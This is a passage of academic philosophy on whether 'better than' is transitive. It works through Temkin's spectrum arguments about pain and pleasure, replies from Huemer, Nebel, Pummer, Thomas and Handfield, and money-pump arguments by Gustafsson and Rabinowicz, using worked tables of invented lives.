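The philosopher Michael Huemer agrees with Broome that transitivity follows from the meaning of "better", and he gives two claims in support. The first is that "better" means having a higher degree of goodness. The second is that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing, not a relation between it and something else. If both claims are true, "better than" is transitive for the same reason that "heavier than" is.

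Someone who holds the essentially comparative view will reject the second claim. Huemer replies that he has no concept of goodness that works as Temkin describes. Temkin can point to his lecture audiences, whose judgments suggest that many people do compare pains in this way. Huemer also finds transitivity extremely intuitive, perhaps more so than any other principle in ethics. People with very different moral views accept it, as he notes, but the judgments that conflict with it are also popular.

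Huemer also gives arguments that don't assume a fixed degree of goodness. One is the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences pays for a series of trades that return her to where she started. Another concerns bundles of pains. Huemer uses a hundred pains, but four are enough to show how it works.

Suppose four pains form a cycle, so that W is better than X, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than W. Someone must suffer either both W and Y or both X and Z. Since W is better than X and Y is better than Z, it seems better to suffer W and Y. But since X is better than Y and Z is better than W, it also seems better to suffer X and Z. Each pair is then both better and worse than the other, which violates asymmetry, a principle Temkin accepts.

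The argument assumes that a bundle gets worse if we replace each pain in it with a worse one. Another of Temkin's examples, which Huemer discusses, gives a reason to be cautious about this. Suppose you make a thousand choices. Each time, you can give a thousand days of pain to one person, a different one each time, or give one day to each of the same 1,010 people. Spreading the pain seems better each time, although it adds ten days to the total. But if you always spread it, 1,010 people suffer for a thousand days each, compared with 1,000 people if you never do. A series of choices that each seem better can therefore produce a worse result, because the single days accumulate in the same lives. Temkin could say that pains suffered by one person also interact, so we can't compare bundles pain by pain.

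A variant with two strangers, Ann and Ben, avoids this problem because neither suffers more than one pain.

| Outcome | Ann's pain | Ben's pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | Y |
| 2 | X | Z |
| 3 | Z | X |

For both strangers, outcome 2 is worse than outcome 1 and outcome 3 is better than outcome 1. But outcomes 2 and 3 differ only in which stranger suffers which pain, so they seem equally good. Someone who believes in cycles and accepts these comparisons must say that one of two equally good outcomes is better than outcome 1 and the other is worse.

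Temkin can accept this, because he thinks the principle that equally good outcomes compare in the same way with everything else depends on the internal aspects view. But if he gives up the principle, he has to accept the odd result that swapping the names of two strangers would change whether an outcome is better than outcome 1, even though it would make no difference to how good that outcome is.

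### Nebel's argument from good and bad lives

Nebel argues that the reasoning behind spectrum arguments also undermines the simpler distinction between good and bad, so that if "better than" forms cycles, we can't fall back on choosing good outcomes over bad ones. In his most powerful example, the lives contain both pleasure and pain. At each step, the pain gets milder and longer, while the pleasure gets more intense and shorter.

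The argument has five premises:

1. Each life in the series is worse than the one before.
2. The last life is better than the first.
3. At least one life in the series is good or bad overall.
4. The lives are not all good, and they are not all bad.
5. Anything better than a good thing is good, and anything worse than a bad thing is bad.

These premises cannot all be true. Premises 1 and 2 put the lives in a cycle, with each life better than the next and the last better than the first. If any life is good, the life before it is better, and therefore also good. Repeating this step around the cycle shows that every life is good. If any life is bad, the same reasoning in the opposite direction shows that every life is bad. Either result contradicts premise 4.

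Nebel's series has 26 lives. The first contains a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure, and the last contains about 33.5 million years of mild pain and three years of ecstasy. A shorter series of five lives, with invented numbers, works the same way. These lives are equally long, and everything in them besides pain and pleasure is neutral.

| Life | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
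| Q1 | Intensity 10 for 1 year | Intensity 2 for 243 years |
| Q2 | Intensity 8 for 3 years | Intensity 4 for 81 years |
| Q3 | Intensity 6 for 9 years | Intensity 6 for 27 years |
| Q4 | Intensity 4 for 27 years | Intensity 8 for 9 years |
| Q5 | Intensity 2 for 81 years | Intensity 10 for 3 years |

At each step the pain lasts three times as long and the pleasure a third as long. Someone who compares neighbouring lives by duration will judge each life worse than the one before. But she may also think Q1 is bad, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for a year of torture, and that Q5 is good, because three years of ecstasy are worth some mild discomfort.

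Since Q1 is not good and Q5 is, some life must be the first good one in the series. Suppose it is Q4, and that Q3 is bad. She must then say that Q3, a bad life, is better than Q4, a good one. If she were choosing between these lives for a future child, she would think it wrong to create a child with Q3 and acceptable to create one with Q4, but she would still think Q3 is the better life.

An opponent of transitivity could avoid the contradiction by denying premise 3 and saying that nothing is good or bad. Nebel finds that absurd, since years of agony are bad if anything is. A milder version treats "good" like "tall". A child who is tall for a kindergartner can be shorter than a man who is short for a basketball player. Perhaps lives, too, are good or bad only by some standard, and our standard shifts as we move along the series. Nebel replies that we can keep the standard fixed by asking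 whether each life is better or worse than an outcome in which nobody exists. Some of the lives still seem better than that and others worse, so the contradiction returns.

Premise 4 is also hard to deny. Anyone who thinks that even Q1 is good, or that even Q5 is bad, can adjust the number of years until one life in the series is good and another is bad.

Temkin's best option is to reject premise 5. On the essentially comparative view, how good an outcome is on its own may have no special bearing on whether it is better than another. Temkin also argues that "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria. A bald spot might keep someone from counting as hairy, however much hair surrounds it, but a small difference in the size of the spot could not by itself settle which of two heads is hairier. Similarly, the features that make a life good might not be the ones that make it better than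 another life.

Nebel doubts this account of hairiness because, if extra hairs can make one head hairier than another despite a slightly larger bald spot, they should also help determine whether a head is hairy at all. He also thinks premise 5 survives even if Temkin is right about hair. For Temkin, one outcome is better than another if there is most reason to prefer it. If Q4 is good and Q3 is better, we have reason to want Q4 and most reason to prefer Q3 to Q4. Nebel finds it hard to understand how someone could want Q4, prefer Q3 to Q4, and yet not want Q3.

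Temkin could reply that the strength of a reason also depends on the comparison. Total pain and pleasure might give us most reason to prefer Q3 to Q4, while intensity determines whether we have reason to want either life at all. Nebel received a similar suggestion from a journal referee and treats it as another version of the view that standards shift. The reply is consistent, but it can rank a bad life above a good one, which makes value much harder to use.

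Nebel's argument threatens Temkin's view more than Broome's or Huemer's appeals to meaning do. It doesn't assume transitivity or a single scale of goodness, and Temkin cannot escape it by choosing another word for "better". Nebel admits that he has no decisive proof of premise 5, but he finds it more plausible than premises 1 and 2 together.

### What each side must deny

Someone who thinks "better than" forms cycles can keep every spectrum judgment, but she must deny that outcomes have a single overall degree of goodness that settles how they compare. To answer the case of the two strangers, she must deny that equally good outcomes always compare in the same way with a third, or reject one of the comparisons in that example. To answer Nebel, she must deny either that whatever is better than a good thing is good, or that anything in his series is good or bad.

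Temkin doesn't say we should give up transitivity. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who decides to let one drop and then catches it just before it hits the ground. He finds transitivity as hard to give up as the judgments that conflict with it.

Someone who thinks "better than" is transitive must reject at least one judgment in every spectrum argument. In the five-life example, she can deny that P5 is better than P1 and accept that 81 years of mild discomfort are no better than a year of torture. Or she can deny one of the adjacent judgments and accept either that at some point a slight drop in intensity makes up for three times as many years of pain, or that the two lives are incommensurable.

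## Which judgment to give up if "better than" is transitive

The five judgments about the lives P1 to P5, which run from a year of torture to 81 years of mild discomfort, form a loop. Someone who drops one judgment can keep the other four, which then rank the lives from best to worst. If she drops the judgment that P3 is better than P4, for example, the ranking is P4, P5, P1, P2, P3. Transitivity then commits her to the reverse of the judgment she dropped, that P4 is better than P3.

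Defenders of transitivity disagree about which judgment in the loop to give up. Some give up more than one so that they don't have to reverse any.

### Accepting that mild pain can outweigh torture

The simplest solution is to drop the endpoint judgment and rank the lives by total pain, from P1 down to P5. But most people find it hard to believe that P5 is worse than P1. *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (Pummer, 2017) lists Norcross, Broome and Huemer among the philosophers who answer that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable.

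Norcross makes this case against Temkin's 1996 example, which compares two lives of about 32 million years each, one with two years of torture and the other with a hangnail throughout. Norcross thinks people misjudge both lives. Two years is a large part of a normal life, so they picture a life ruined by torture. But two years out of 32 million is proportionally about 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Spread evenly over the long life, the torture would come to ten seconds every five years, which Norcross thinks would clearly not seem worse than a constant hangnail. People also underestimate the hangnail, because they can hardly imagine having one for even a few years.

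His point about the hangnail is more convincing than his point about the torture. Ten seconds of torture every five years would not wear a person down as two continuous years would, so spreading the torture out may make it less bad.

Temkin replies that the durations could be much shorter. We can get from red to violet in twelve small steps. If pain is similar, twelve steps that each double the duration would lead from two years of torture to 8,192 years of a hangnail. Norcross objects that colours are not better or worse than one another, so the comparison cannot show whether doubling the duration would outweigh reducing the pain by one-twelfth of its range.

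In another version, Temkin gives torture an intensity of 100 and an uncomfortable limp an intensity of 11. He starts with two days of torture, then repeatedly cuts the intensity by 20 per cent and doubles the duration. After ten steps he reaches 5.6 years of the limp, which most people can imagine. Norcross rejects the scale. He once limped while recovering from torn ankle ligaments, and he remembers the fresh injury as far more than nine times as bad as the limp. He expects that torture would be many times worse than the injury. If torture were a hundred times as bad as the limp, the same cuts would take 21 steps, and the limp would last about 11,500 years.

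Temkin also suggests that there could be creatures whose pains range from torture to a hangnail in only a few small steps, even if ours do not. One such possible creature would be enough to refute transitivity. Norcross asks us to imagine a creature whose worst pain is a broken leg and whose mildest is a sprained ankle. Twelve small steps might cover its whole range. But 8,192 years of a sprained ankle would clearly not be better than two years of a broken leg, so the endpoint judgment would fail. For that judgment to hold, the two pains must be far apart, so the steps between them must be either large or numerous.

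Each of Rachels's two examples has an advantage that the other lacks. The headaches are easy to imagine, and the steps between the 26 lives are hard to doubt.

Distrust of intuitions about large numbers also applies to the adjacent judgments. Near the end of Temkin's series, people have to compare 16 million years of a hangnail with 32 million years of a slightly milder one. A defender of the additive ranking could reply that people don't need to picture these totals, because they can judge that two years of the milder pain are worse than one year of the other and multiply both by 16 million. This reply assumes that the badness of pain adds up year by year, which people who hold the endpoint judgment have reason to doubt.

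Norcross thinks we often already accept that small harms can outweigh large ones when they fall on different people. Raising a speed limit makes life more convenient for many people and leads to a few deaths, yet it can be an improvement. Our accepting this may only show that we ignore small risks, an objection Rachels made to Sidgwick's similar argument about agony.

A defender of the endpoint judgment can also make a more modest claim than Temkin's. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield agrees that we are badly equipped to judge millions of years of discomfort. He therefore drops the claim that no amount of mild discomfort could be worse than torture, and claims only that a mosquito bite lasting a fixed number of years is better than a month of torture. He links the two with a series of twelve experiences, including food poisoning, flu and a sprained ankle.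 Norcross's arguments have much less force against this version, and Handfield is more confident of his endpoint judgment than of the eleven judgments that compare neighboring experiences in the series.

### Drawing a line between neighbouring pains

Handfield doubts the adjacent judgments because there are so many of them. The endpoint judgment is a single comparison between two very different experiences, but the argument also depends on every adjacent judgment in the series being true. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of each of 80 adjacent judgments. If the judgments were independent, she should be only about 45 per cent sure that all of them are true. This figure exaggerates the doubt, because the judgments all rest on the same principle about trading intensity for duration and so are not independent. But smaller steps still increase the number of judgments that have to be true.

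The most direct way to reject an adjacent judgment is to draw a line between two intensities. Suppose any pain with an intensity above 5 is worse than any pain below 5, and between two pains on the same side of the line, the one with less total pain is better. The ranking from best to worst is then P4, P5, P1, P2, P3. It keeps the endpoint judgment and every adjacent judgment except that P3 is better than P4.

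Knapp (2007) argues in *Trading Quality for Quantity* that people draw lines like this all the time. A scholar might accept a less contented life so that her work would still be influential fifty years after her death. But she might refuse if losing the same amount of contentment would make her life unhappy. Knapp also cites a case from Scanlon in which a man is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

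Such lines can be more or less strict. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz report the philosopher James Griffin's distinction between "trumping" and "discontinuity". If severe pain trumps mild pain, even a second of severe pain is worse than any amount of mild pain. If there is only a discontinuity, some longer period of severe pain, such as a year, is worse than any amount of mild pain. The second view is easier to accept, but it still requires a line somewhere between mild and severe pain.

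Pummer objects that any such line makes value "hypersensitive" to intensity. With the line at 5, nine years of pain at intensity 5.01 would be worse than a billion years at 4.99, although a person could barely feel the difference between the two pains.

A defender of the endpoint judgment might avoid drawing a line by saying that extra time matters less and less as a pain goes on. Temkin once described his own view similarly, in a passage Knapp quotes. He gave two years of torture a badness of 7 and said that a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. We could score the five lives by multiplying intensity by years/(years + 1), so that as a pain lasts longer, its score approaches its intensity but never reaches it.

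| Life | Calculation | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 × 1/2 | 5.00 |
| P2 | 8 × 3/4 | 6.00 |
| P3 | 6 × 9/10 | 5.40 |
| P4 | 4 × 27/28 | 3.86 |
| P5 | 2 × 81/82 | 1.98 |

The ranking is now P5, P4, P1, P3, P2. There is no line, and P5 ranks above P1, but the formula contradicts three of the four judgments about adjacent pairs.

Pummer finds this kind of view very implausible too, and he supports his objection with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you die immediately. If it lands tails, you suffer a certain pain for a thousand years and then die. You are offered a change that lets you eat a candy bar before dying if the coin lands heads, but extends the pain to a million years if it lands tails. Accepting seems absurd. But for a pain of intensity 2, the formula gives a thousand years a badness of 1.998 and a million years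 a badness of almost exactly 2. If the candy bar is worth even 0.01 on the same scale, the formula implies that you should accept.

### A line that shrinking steps never reach

Binmore and Voorhoeve's comparison with Zeno's paradox may offer a way to avoid these problems. In their comparison, the cuts in intensity keep shrinking, so the series never reaches mild discomfort. If they are right, someone can accept that extra duration always outweighs some small cut in intensity and still deny that mild discomfort is ever worse than torture.

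An invented formula shows how. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity minus 2, multiplied by its duration. A sequence of pains starts at intensity 10, and each step halves the distance to 2 and triples the duration. Badness increases by half at each step, so each pain is worse than the one before. But a pain of intensity 2 has zero badness, however long it lasts.

The formula still has a line, now at the very end of the spectrum. Enough pain of intensity 2.001 is worse than a year of torture, but no amount of pain of intensity 2 is. Steps that keep shrinking never cross this line, but fixed steps do, such as the two-point cuts in the original example. With those cuts, the five lives have badness scores of 8, 18, 36, 54 and 0, so P4 is worse than P5 and the ranking from best to worst is P5, P1, P2, P3, P4.

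The formula therefore conflicts with Carlson's version of the claim about adjacent pains, in which a longer duration outweighs the same small cut in intensity, whatever the starting intensity. Carlson adds that Temkin doesn't strictly need a general claim, because one finite series with compelling judgments would be enough. So no one can use the comparison with Zeno to keep all five judgments about P1 to P5.

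### Why a cycle does not avoid the jump

Pummer argues that people who accept cycles also face hypersensitivity, so avoiding it is not a reason to give up transitivity. His argument doesn't rely on transitivity because it compares each pain directly with torture.

Applied to the five lives, the argument starts from P1, which is one year of pain at intensity 10. Two years at that intensity would obviously be worse. If a long enough pain at one intensity is worse than P1, it seems that a slightly milder pain would also be worse than P1 if it lasted much longer. Some number of years at intensity 8 should therefore be worse than P1, and the same should hold for intensities 6, 4 and 2. It would follow that some number of years of mild discomfort is worse than a year of torture. Pummer notes that the argument also works with a fixed increase in duration, such as tripling. If P3 is worse than P1,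 then P4 should be too, because its pain is only slightly milder than P3's and lasts three times as long.

Someone who keeps all five judgments has to say that the answer changes at some intensity. Under the rule the last section used to illustrate Temkin's view, intensity decides only when two pains differ by at least eight points. Five years of pain at intensity 2.1 would then be worse than P1, because the difference in intensity is only 7.9 and the total pain is greater. But pain at intensity 2, just a tenth of a point lower, would not be worse than P1 however long it lasted.

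Temkin could reply that duration matters differently in different comparisons, so a longer duration might offset a small drop in intensity when neighbouring pains are compared with each other, but not offset the same drop when both are compared with torture. Pummer accepts that this is possible but finds it very implausible, even if we set transitivity aside. He concludes that spectrum arguments give us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. His argument means, at least, that hypersensitivity is not a problem unique to drawing a line.

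Pummer's version is also a sorites argument. It starts from a judgment that is clearly true and, on the premise that no small step makes the judgment false, ends with one that seems false. He compares it with an argument about hair. If a head is not bald, then a head with many more hairs, spread over a slightly smaller area, is not bald either. By repeating this step, we reach a head whose only hair is an extremely thick ponytail growing from one square inch at the back, and we have to say that it is not bald.

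Pummer agrees with Temkin that the original spectrum argument is not a sorites argument, because it compares each pain with its neighbour. But he thinks anyone who accepts the trade-offs in the original should also accept those in his version. This would explain why so many people suspect a sorites when they first hear a spectrum argument.

### Leaving the line vague

If vagueness is the problem, we may not need to say exactly where the line is. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) supports this approach with an example in which vagueness is clearly the problem. Thomas defines one pleasure as "outdoing" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and also contains more pleasure in total. In his example, a series starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long. Each seems to outdo the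 one before, because it contains more pleasure in total and a slight drop in intensity cannot turn ecstasy into something else. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable and never ecstatic, so it cannot outdo the first.

Nobody needs to conclude that "outdoes" is not transitive, because Thomas defines it by two comparisons, "at least as long" and "more in total", that are both plainly transitive. The argument fails because "ecstatic" is vague.

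The same could be true of "severe pain." Suppose pains of intensity 10 and 8 are clearly severe, a pain of intensity 2 clearly isn't, and pains of intensity 6 and 4 are borderline. We could then reasonably draw the line in three places. If severe pain is always worse than other pain, and total pain decides between pains on the same side of the line, each choice of line gives a different ranking.

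| Line between severe and other pain | Ranking from best to worst | Judgment rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Between 8 and 6 | P3, P4, P5, P1, P2 | P2 is better than P3 |
| Between 6 and 4 | P4, P5, P1, P2, P3 | P3 is better than P4 |
| Between 4 and 2 | P5, P1, P2, P3, P4 | P4 is better than P5 |

Thomas illustrates his view with supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. On this theory, a claim is true if it holds wherever we could reasonably draw the line, false if it holds nowhere, and indeterminate otherwise. The judgments that P5 is better than P1 and that P1 is better than P2 are therefore true. Each of the other three judgments holds for two of the three lines, so it is indeterminate. But each line makes one of them fail, so they can't all be true.

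With smaller steps, each judgment comes closer to being true. If the intensity fell by 0.1 at a time, the line could be in any of 60 places between 8 and 2, and each doubtful judgment would be false for only one of them. Thomas suggests that people find the steps convincing because they are nearly true in this sense. A conclusion that follows from a few nearly true claims is also nearly true, but a long chain of such claims can lead to a false conclusion.

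This view doesn't remove the jump that Pummer objects to. Wherever we draw the line, a slight cut in intensity outweighs a much longer duration, but no particular step is definitely the one where this happens. Thomas points out that supervaluationists already say the same about "tall", so a theory of vagueness has to deal with the problem anyway.

Parfit, like Rachels, objected that the steps in a spectrum argument are supposed to make a difference, unlike those in a sorites. Thomas replies that the same is true of "outdoes", since each pleasure is supposed to definitely outdo the one before, and vagueness still explains the puzzle.

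Temkin has a subtler objection. In a row of ever shorter people, it makes sense that we eventually reach someone who is not tall. But if each life in a spectrum is worse than the one before, each step should take us further from a life that is better than P1. Thomas answers that the lives don't definitely keep getting worse, because some of the steps are indeterminate. The number of lines on which a life is worse than P1 does fall steadily. In the table, P2 is worse than P1 on all three lines, P3 on two, P4 on one and P5 on none.

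These replies show that vagueness could explain a spectrum argument, though Thomas doesn't claim it explains every one. Knapp, who defended a similar view earlier, admits a more serious difficulty. His explanation assumes that we judge mild discomfort better than torture because they are different kinds of pain, but Temkin suggested to him that the size of the difference might matter instead. If so, no comparison in the series is borderline, because neighbouring pains clearly differ by a little and the endpoints clearly differ by a lot.

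We could decide between these explanations by finding two pains of the same kind that differ in intensity as much as torture and a hangnail do, but Knapp can't think of any other difference that large. He prefers his own explanation mainly because it saves transitivity. That is a good reason for someone already confident of transitivity, but it won't persuade someone who doubts it.

### Leaving neighbours unranked

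Handfield prefers to call some neighbouring pains incommensurable. He imagines a man who chooses between pairs of experiences from the series of twelve. The man usually prefers the shorter, more intense experience, and he prefers the mosquito bite to torture. But at two points in the series, one between flu and a longer migraine, he cannot decide. He wants to keep whichever experience he already has, even if offered a small bonus to switch, just as a slightly higher salary did not settle the choice between law and the clarinet.

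At least two pairs of neighbours among the five lives must be incommensurable. Suppose only P3 and P4 were. By the other judgments, P4 would still be better than P5, P5 better than P1, P1 better than P2, and P2 better than P3. By transitivity, P4 would then be better than P3, so the two would not be incommensurable.

If there are two gaps, one between P2 and P3 and one between P4 and P5, the three remaining judgments form two separate chains. In one, P5 is better than P1, which is better than P2, and in the other, P3 is better than P4. Nobody has to reverse a judgment, and the result is a partial order.

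These two gaps make other pairs incommensurable too. If P1 were better than P3, then P5 would be better than P4, because P5 is better than P1 and P3 is better than P4. But P4 and P5 are incommensurable. If P3 were better than P1, it would also be better than P2, but P2 and P3 are incommensurable as well. So P1 and P3 must be incommensurable. The same reasoning applies to every pair with one life from each chain, so two gaps between neighbours leave six of the ten pairs unranked.

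P3 and P5 are then the only lives that are not worse than any other. Someone who takes this view can't say that 81 years of mild discomfort are better or worse than nine years of pain at intensity 6. This seems acceptable, because many people would find that comparison difficult anyway. Handfield admits he can't say where the gaps are in a real spectrum, but he points out that Temkin can't say which three pains violate transitivity either.

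The gaps have to be more extreme if no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than torture. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, conclude that the incommensurability must then be "radical", which they consider a significant drawback. Suppose that at every intensity, we could make a slightly milder pain definitely worse by making it last long enough. We could then build a series from torture to mild discomfort in which each pain is definitely worse than the one before, and by transitivity the mild discomfort would be worse than torture. So at some point in the spectrum, a slightly milder pain must never become definitely worse than the pain just above it in intensity, even if it lasts a billion times as long.

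This is close to the hypersensitivity that Pummer objects to. Pummer finds the claim that the longer pain is never worse only slightly less implausible than the claim that it is always better. Handfield and Rabinowicz think views based on vagueness have a similar problem, because these views need radical indeterminacy. Handfield's own version with fixed durations is less exposed to this problem, because it allows that a long enough mosquito bite might be worse than a month of torture.

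Thomas raises a different difficulty. If two neighbouring pains are incommensurable, it is unclear why almost everyone thinks the longer one is worse. He suggests that vagueness could explain this, since two pains might be incommensurable while it is still nearly true that one is worse.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer another explanation, developed for Parfit's series of ever larger populations. They argue that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before, and that "almost better than", unlike "better than", is not transitive. They compare spectrum arguments to Condorcet's paradox, which the three rankings in the table of lines can illustrate. If we treat each ranking as a voter, a majority prefers P1 to P2, P2 to P3, P3 to P4, P4 to P5, and P5 to P1. Every ranking is transitive, but the majority judgments form the original cycle. People who are drawn to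 all three rankings could therefore end up with cyclic judgments even if nothing about the value of the lives is cyclic.

### How each position orders the five lives

The rows for threshold views use the lines and gaps from the examples above, and a different line or gap would change the order.

| Position | Judgment rejected | Resulting order, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pain adds up without limit | P5 is better than P1 | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 |
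| Sharp line between intensities 6 and 4 | P3 is better than P4 | P4, P5, P1, P2, P3 |
| Extra time matters less and less | P2 is better than P3, P3 than P4, and P4 than P5 | P5, P4, P1, P3, P2 |
| Line at mild discomfort itself | P4 is better than P5 | P5, P1, P2, P3, P4 |
| Vague line somewhere between 8 and 2 | One of P2 over P3, P3 over P4 and P4 over P5, but it is indeterminate which | P5, P1, P2, with no definite place for P3 or P4 |
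| Incommensurable neighbours | P2 is better than P3, and P4 is better than P5 | Two separate chains: P5, P1, P2 and P3, P4 |

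## Whether cyclic judgments can guide choice

Someone who keeps all five judgments about the lives P1 to P5 faces two practical objections. Other people could exploit her by offering her a series of trades that leaves her worse off. And if she has to choose from all five lives, she has no best one to choose. These problems can arise separately, since she may have to pick one life from the whole set even if nobody ever tries to exploit her.

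### A money pump with three jobs

The usual example of such exploitation is the money pump, which Huemer uses to defend transitivity. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers the more prestigious job when the salaries are close, but a $1,000 difference matters more to her than prestige. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

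She already has an offer of A. In Gustafsson's story the dean takes a $20 bribe for each swap, but a $1 fee works just as well.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

She now has the job she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

The pump works only if she is willing to pay something for each improvement. Gustafsson argues that if she prefers C to A, she must prefer it by some margin, and the dean can set his fee below that margin. She must also consider each trade as if no other offers would follow. If she does this only because the dean has hidden his plan, her loss need not show that she is irrational, since anyone can lose money to a person who knows more. A convincing pump therefore has to work on someone who knows the whole plan in advance.

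### When the person looks ahead

The three trades above don't pass this test. If the candidate knows which offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 poorer. Refusing the second would leave her with C and only $1 poorer, which she prefers. She therefore plans to make the first trade and refuse the second. She pays $1 for a job she prefers to the one she had, so nobody has exploited her.

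Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on people who reason backwards, provided the exploiter is persistent. In a version that Gustafsson discusses, the exploiter repeats offers that the person has refused. But in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) criticise the assumption behind such reasoning, which is that after making an irrational choice, the person would be rational from then on.

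Gustafsson's book uses a pump that avoids this problem by asking for the money first. The dean tells the candidate, who still holds A, that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay $1 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B for free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C for free.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first, then, she is choosing between A with a dollar less and B, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Since accepting any offer ends the negotiation, the argument doesn't require her to trust herself to be rational after a mistake.

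Gustafsson extends the method to cycles of any length, with a disturbing result for the five lives. Suppose a woman is due to live P1, the year of torture. She can pay $1 to keep it. If she refuses, she is offered free swaps for P2, P3, P4 and P5, one at a time. At the last offer she would take P5 rather than P1. But she would take P4 rather than wait for P5, P3 rather than wait for P4, and P2 rather than wait for P3. Her first choice is therefore between P2 and P1 with a dollar less. She prefers the second, so she pays for a year of torture. She could have had P5, 81 years of mild discomfort, for free by refusing the first four offers.

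### Refusing, planning and remembering

Rachels replies that a rational person would refuse to trade. If X and Y were the only options that mattered, she would prefer X because it is better. But when X, Y and Z are all available, she can keep X while knowing that Z is better. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* quotes a similar reply from Temkin, who says the money pump shows only that it would be irrational to keep such preferences and also act on them repeatedly.

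Handfield finds these replies ad hoc, because neither comes with a general account of when to act on a judgment that one option is better. Refusing is also harder to justify when the dean asks for his dollar first. Gustafsson considers a rule under which the candidate should refuse, because she would never choose A minus a dollar if she could pick directly from all the options. But she expects to end up with B if she refuses, and she prefers A minus a dollar to B.

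She might instead plan to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson considers the last offer, when only A and C are left. If she still prefers C, all things considered, then sticking to the plan means choosing what she likes less, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan has made her prefer A, she can refuse without choosing what she likes less, but her preferences are no longer cyclic. In that case, he says, the argument against cyclic preferences has succeeded.

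Rachels can resist the first half of this dilemma. He thinks a rational person doesn't always prefer what is better, so she could judge C better than A but still prefer to keep A. She could then stick to her plan without acting against her preferences. Rachels still has to explain to Handfield why this person should prefer A at that point.

The candidate could also let her preferences depend on her past choices. She could treat paying for A when she could have had it for free as a different outcome from keeping A. She might then prefer B to paying for A, and so refuse to pay. Gustafsson objects that if we could divide outcomes this finely without limit, no series of choices would count as irrational. He allows a division only where a rational person could care about the difference.

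One of his examples shows where such a division makes sense. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But she prefers mountaineering to staying at home if those are her only options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. "Staying at home" therefore covers two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, and she can reasonably care about the difference. Earlier choices can also matter morally. If the housing officer has already promised the flat to the Allens, giving it to the Carters breaks a promise. Such differences are harder to find in the pain cases, because a year of torture feels the same whatever the person turned down.

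People who leave some options unranked face a milder version of the problem. Suppose someone judges P1 better than P2 and considers P3 incommensurable with both. She might swap P1 for P3 and then P3 for P2, and end up with a worse life than she started with. Handfield cites a rule from the economist Michael Mandler that would prevent this. Under the rule, she keeps what she has unless the alternative is strictly better. The rule does not protect someone with cyclic judgments, because every trade in the pump is for something she judges strictly better.

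### From irrational preferences to false judgments

Gustafsson uses the money pump to argue against cyclic preferences. He doesn't claim that such preferences are likely to cost anyone money, and he thinks it irrelevant that few people will ever meet an exploiter, because being rational should not depend on luck. To conclude from his argument that "better than" is transitive, a critic needs another premise, such as that a rational person always prefers the better of two outcomes. Rachels rejects that premise. The money pump is therefore a weaker objection to cyclic value than the arguments from the meaning of "better" would be if they succeeded.

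The money pump still matters for moral decisions, because what the person loses with each switch can be anything they care about. Suppose the housing officer switches to a better allocation whenever she sees one, and each switch delays the move by a day. She starts with the Allens, switches to the Carters, then to the Baileys, then back to the Allens, who move in three days late without anyone having gained. So "always switch to the better option" is a bad policy for someone with her judgments, but it could be bad even if all three judgments were true.

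A money pump also needs options that someone can swap back and forth, and some moral cycles don't offer them. A planner deciding which population will exist can change her mind between A, A+ and B before she acts. Once A+ exists, she can't return to A, because getting rid of the ten billion added people would produce a different outcome from never having created them.

### Choosing from the whole set

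The second objection doesn't need an exploiter. Applied to all ten pairs of lives, the eight-point rule that illustrated Temkin's view gives these results:

| Life | Better than | Worse than |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2, P3, P4 | P5 |
| P2 | P3, P4, P5 | P1 |
| P3 | P4, P5 | P1, P2 |
| P4 | P5 | P1, P2, P3 |
| P5 | P1 | P2, P3, P4 |

Every life is worse than at least one other. If a person may choose an option only when nothing available is better, she is not permitted to choose any of them. Handfield imagines someone who concludes that all choices are equally rational, picks at random and ends up with the torture. He finds it absurd to call this rational, given that the endpoint judgment is convincing because torture is so bad.

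Horta argues that the question of which option is best has several possible answers, whether or not "better than" is transitive. Someone who cares most about keeping the pain short, or about minimising total pain, will choose P1. Someone who cares most about intensity will choose P5. Someone who rules out any pain above intensity 5 and then minimises total pain will choose P4. This last person will have to go against her judgment that P3 is better than P4, but Horta points out that those who accept transitivity and those who reject it both face this difficulty.

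Another of Horta's candidates is the option that people most strongly prefer to the next one in the series. If P1 counts as next after P5, this would be P5, since the preference for mild discomfort over torture is the strongest. Horta thinks this answer is harder for opponents of transitivity to defend, because without a ranking they have no reason to treat the order of the series as special. In a series with smaller steps, the second-mildest pain would also seem better than torture, and by a wider margin, since it is better than the mildest one.

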